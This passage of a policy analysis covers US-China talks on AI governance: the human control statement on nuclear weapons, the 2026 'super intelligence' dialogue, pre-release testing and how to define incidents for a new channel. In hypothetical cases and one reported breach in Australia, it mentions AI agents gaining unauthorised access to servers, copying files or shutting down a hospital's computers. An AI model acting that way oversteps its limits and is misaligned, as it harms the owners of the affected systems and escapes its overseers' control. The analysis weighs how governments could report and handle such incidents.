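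The meeting produced no joint statement. Both governments called it constructive and wanted to continue, and Geopolitechs expected a second round. None followed for two years, and neither government seems to have given a public reason. The change of president in January 2025 may explain part of the delay, but not the eight months before it. A more likely cause is that neither side got what it wanted. China wanted relief from export controls, which the Americans wouldn't negotiate, and the Americans wanted to discuss dangers that China considered less urgent.

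### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in November 2024, when both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Concordia AI credits the Geneva dialogue with producing it. The dialogue may have helped, but the United States had already adopted much the same rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

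MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated over when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. Each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Sunstein describes something similar among judges, who can agree on an outcome without settling the theory behind it.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president believes the report and orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the statement requires.

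Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling such risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use. He would also extend the understanding to Britain, France and Russia. Nuclear command is one of the easier subjects to keep free of political content, because none of these proposals requires the two countries to define misuse or discuss what chatbots may say.

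### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent said the new talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that the two sides had discussed AI during their consultations on economic and trade issues. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts this as the first round and names Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as its chairs.

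The people who negotiate tariffs are also running the AI talks. This gives the talks political weight, but it also makes it easy to tie them to other disputes. An official who is unhappy about chip exports can become less helpful about AI incidents.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording in the table comes from *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The last row compares what the two sides reported about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen.

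| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Topics | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Human control, as reported after Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions | AI must remain under human control |

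The White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still calling the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

This probably makes little difference for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, so a later administration could argue that the dialogue never covered ordinary chatbots. The Chinese name is too broad, since it could cover anything from a runaway agent to a video recommendation.

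Neither announcement listed the risks. The closest thing to a list came from Bessent, who, according to Yeni Şafak, suggested that the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. That is almost the IDAIS agenda, but it was one official's description, and China hasn't published a matching one.

Trump sounded less committed. *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, says he told an audience on September 29 that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals.

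### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a person is involved.

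These are quite different rules. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid these guns, while the second would allow them, since shooting down a missile isn't launching a major operation.

VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so those statements can't show which version the leaders meant. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

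Xi's sentence is consistent with Bessent's report but doesn't confirm it. Xi had used similar words in his July speech, which wasn't about weapons. Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately, or he may have heard a specific promise in a general remark. Anyone who cites the agreement should call it Bessent's account until China describes it in the same terms.

Even a confirmed agreement would need more detail. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.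 An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour would count as "involved" but would probably be exercising little judgment over each one.

The leaders' meeting and the AI dialogue were separate events. On November 21, United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue's next round for November 27 and were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. There seems to be no published report that this round took place, and no published agenda or joint text.

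### Testing models before release

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This seemingly technical exchange could easily bring political content back into the talks, because Chinese pre-release assessment covers political output.

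A Chinese official could describe China's testing rules accurately and still spend most of the session on questions about core socialist values. The American side would have trouble calling this irrelevant, since it had asked how China tests models before release. Some Chinese experts already think China's rules are more advanced than America's.

The American system gives the visitors less to study. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that Trump signed in June. Developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. But the order doesn't mention testing, and the only purpose it states for the access is to identify which models the order covers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, has separate evaluation agreements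 with five companies. It isn't clear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

Chinese reports of Bessent's plan changed it slightly. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) says he hoped to exchange *guifan* (规范), or norms and specifications, for testing large models. A *guifan* is more formal than a "best practice", and the word could describe one of TC260's documents. The channel also left out "before their release". It was summarising a speech, so the wording doesn't show that it meant to change the agenda, but an interpreter could make the same changes at the meeting.

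In the Chinese business outlet Caixin on November 24, Gilad Abiri went further than Bessent by arguing that the dialogue should cover what developers must do before they release a system. An American delegation would struggle to discuss such duties, because its government has just said it won't require a licence or approval.

Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks for AI models. The academy once classified chemical safety tests under content security, so an American institute that joined would need to check each benchmark before using the combined score.

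Taking part in an exchange of practice doesn't commit anyone to adopt what they hear, so an American can listen to an hour on political refusals and remain unpersuaded. But a broadly worded summary of the meeting could cause problems. If it reads "Both sides affirmed the importance of safety testing before release," a Chinese regulator could claim international support for its whole assessment, including its political content. A narrower summary, such as "Both sides described how they test models for help with biological weapons," would not support that claim.

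American officials can also bring political content into the talks by accident. In June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, suggested that the two governments exchange information about how they align advanced AI with human values. He was presumably thinking of technical alignment research. But China has an official list of values and a testing standard based on it, and a Chinese delegation could reasonably have presented both in such an exchange.

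### What counts as an incident

The incident channel has a similar weakness, because neither government has said what counts as an incident. Bessent speaks only of "serious incidents". Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

American analysts suggested several thresholds in interviews with VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems,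 she would want both leaders told quickly.

None of the three proposed reporting political speech. Still, their thresholds give different results when applied to invented cases:

| Incident | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent breaks into a Chinese company's server and changes nothing | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A test agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
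| A public chatbot tells Chinese users about a banned protest | No | No | Probably not |
| A test agent copies a ministry's files and posts evidence of corruption | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone posts a fake video of a central banker and starts a bank run | No | Possibly | Possibly |

A politically damaging answer from a chatbot would probably stay outside the channel under all three proposals. A leak is harder to keep out, because the agent had to break into a computer to get the files and the Chinese government would have a fair claim to know about the break-in. It might then use the same call to ask an American company to take the documents down.

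The drafters could deal with this by limiting a notice to certain facts, such as how the agent got in, which computers it reached and whether it is still running. Requests to remove published material would have to go through another route, where the American side could refuse them without damaging the channel.

Chinese practice gives some reason to expect a wider definition. China's national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023, has a category for "information content security" incidents. An official who used this standard as the starting point for the AI channel would bring in political content by default.

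In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, cited Chinese negotiators in describing three subjects for the November round, according to a summary in Zaobao. The first was how to classify risks, including which risks count as major and what model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The second was the reporting procedure, with deadlines, a list of information to share and consequences for failing to report. The third was placing AI governance in a broader framework of exchange. On this subject, the writer mentioned that deepfakes could damage social trust.

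The first two subjects would make the channel more useful. The third could widen its scope a great deal, because "social trust" is about as vague as "social stability". In a commentary on the new dialogue, the state-run site China Economic Net similarly listed false information first among AI's risks, ahead of privacy, bias and malicious misuse. Although these are media commentaries and not negotiating positions, they are a reason for the American side to ask early whether a deepfake could ever count as an incident.

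Agreeing on a threshold won't be enough. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, since officials can't pass on what companies haven't disclosed. Both would also need technical staff who can tell a runaway agent from an ordinary hacker.

Incidents in third countries are another gap. According to VOA, Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Under the trigger Triolo describes, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to tell the other about this breach, though both would probably want to know.

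### Proposals for narrow official talks

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most detailed case for a modest agenda. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and explain how they identify, test for and reduce a few risks. The two governments would not negotiate, and neither would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a concession. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action.

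Their first list has three kinds of risk: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They would keep several other subjects out:

- **Export controls**, which already have their own politics.
- **Pressure on China to restrict open models**, meaning models that anyone can download. China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the United States doesn't restrict its own.
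- **Chinese access to the strongest American models.** A Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive refused.

Censorship isn't on either list, presumably because it falls outside their main test, which is whether people can treat a risk as a technical problem. That test is weaker than it seems, because blocking political answers also becomes a technical problem once someone supplies a list of forbidden subjects. Their list of specific risks does more to keep political content out than the general test does.

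Xiao Qian makes similar proposals. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises in which each side works through the same imagined emergency. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both sides could use an exercise on that danger to learn what they would need to hear from each other in the first hour, without having to agree about anything else.

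Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges to be mutual, a condition that American proposals tend to leave out. She says China won't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States has defined by itself. If the Americans bring their own list of dangerous capabilities and expect China to test for them, the Chinese side can ask for something from its own list in return, and that list includes content security. It would be safer for the two sides to write a single list together from the beginning.

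### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on limits difficult. McGuire had earlier hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

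MacCarthy and Schonander argue that talks can be useful without constraining anyone. McGuire partly agrees, since he thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University expects even less at first. His "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If these low expectations are right, the talks should be judged by whether the participants learned something, and a lack of signed commitments is weak evidence of failure.

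Another objection is that China will keep raising export controls, but so far it has complained about them without making them a condition for talking. It raised them in Geneva, and China Daily complained in a November 12 editorial that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology sales to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, yet Xi still met Trump that week and spoke about keeping AI under human control. China could still make export controls a condition, particularly while trade officials are in charge of both subjects.

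Sceptics can also argue that unwritten promises are worthless because nobody can check them. China-US Focus made this point about parallel statements in 2024, before Bessent gave his account of the Shenzhen meeting. The best reply is that some promises don't need checking. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by itself, so each has reason to keep its word even if the other might cheat. But that reply doesn't work for rules that make a military give up some advantage. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does. A general who believes the other side has removed people from its decisions will be tempted to do the same.

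The record of an earlier US–China hotline gives reason to doubt that the incident channel will work well. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since. For the same reason, China-US Focus doubted that an AI hotline would be worth much.

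Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", which is probably the most practical answer. That habit may be starting to form, since military officials from both countries held the first meeting of a crisis communication group in Washington on November 2 and 3. For AI, technicians could use the channel every month to report small breaches and test whether messages get through. If China suspended it over Taiwan, the Americans would at least notice within weeks, before they needed to explain why an American agent was inside a Chinese power company's network.
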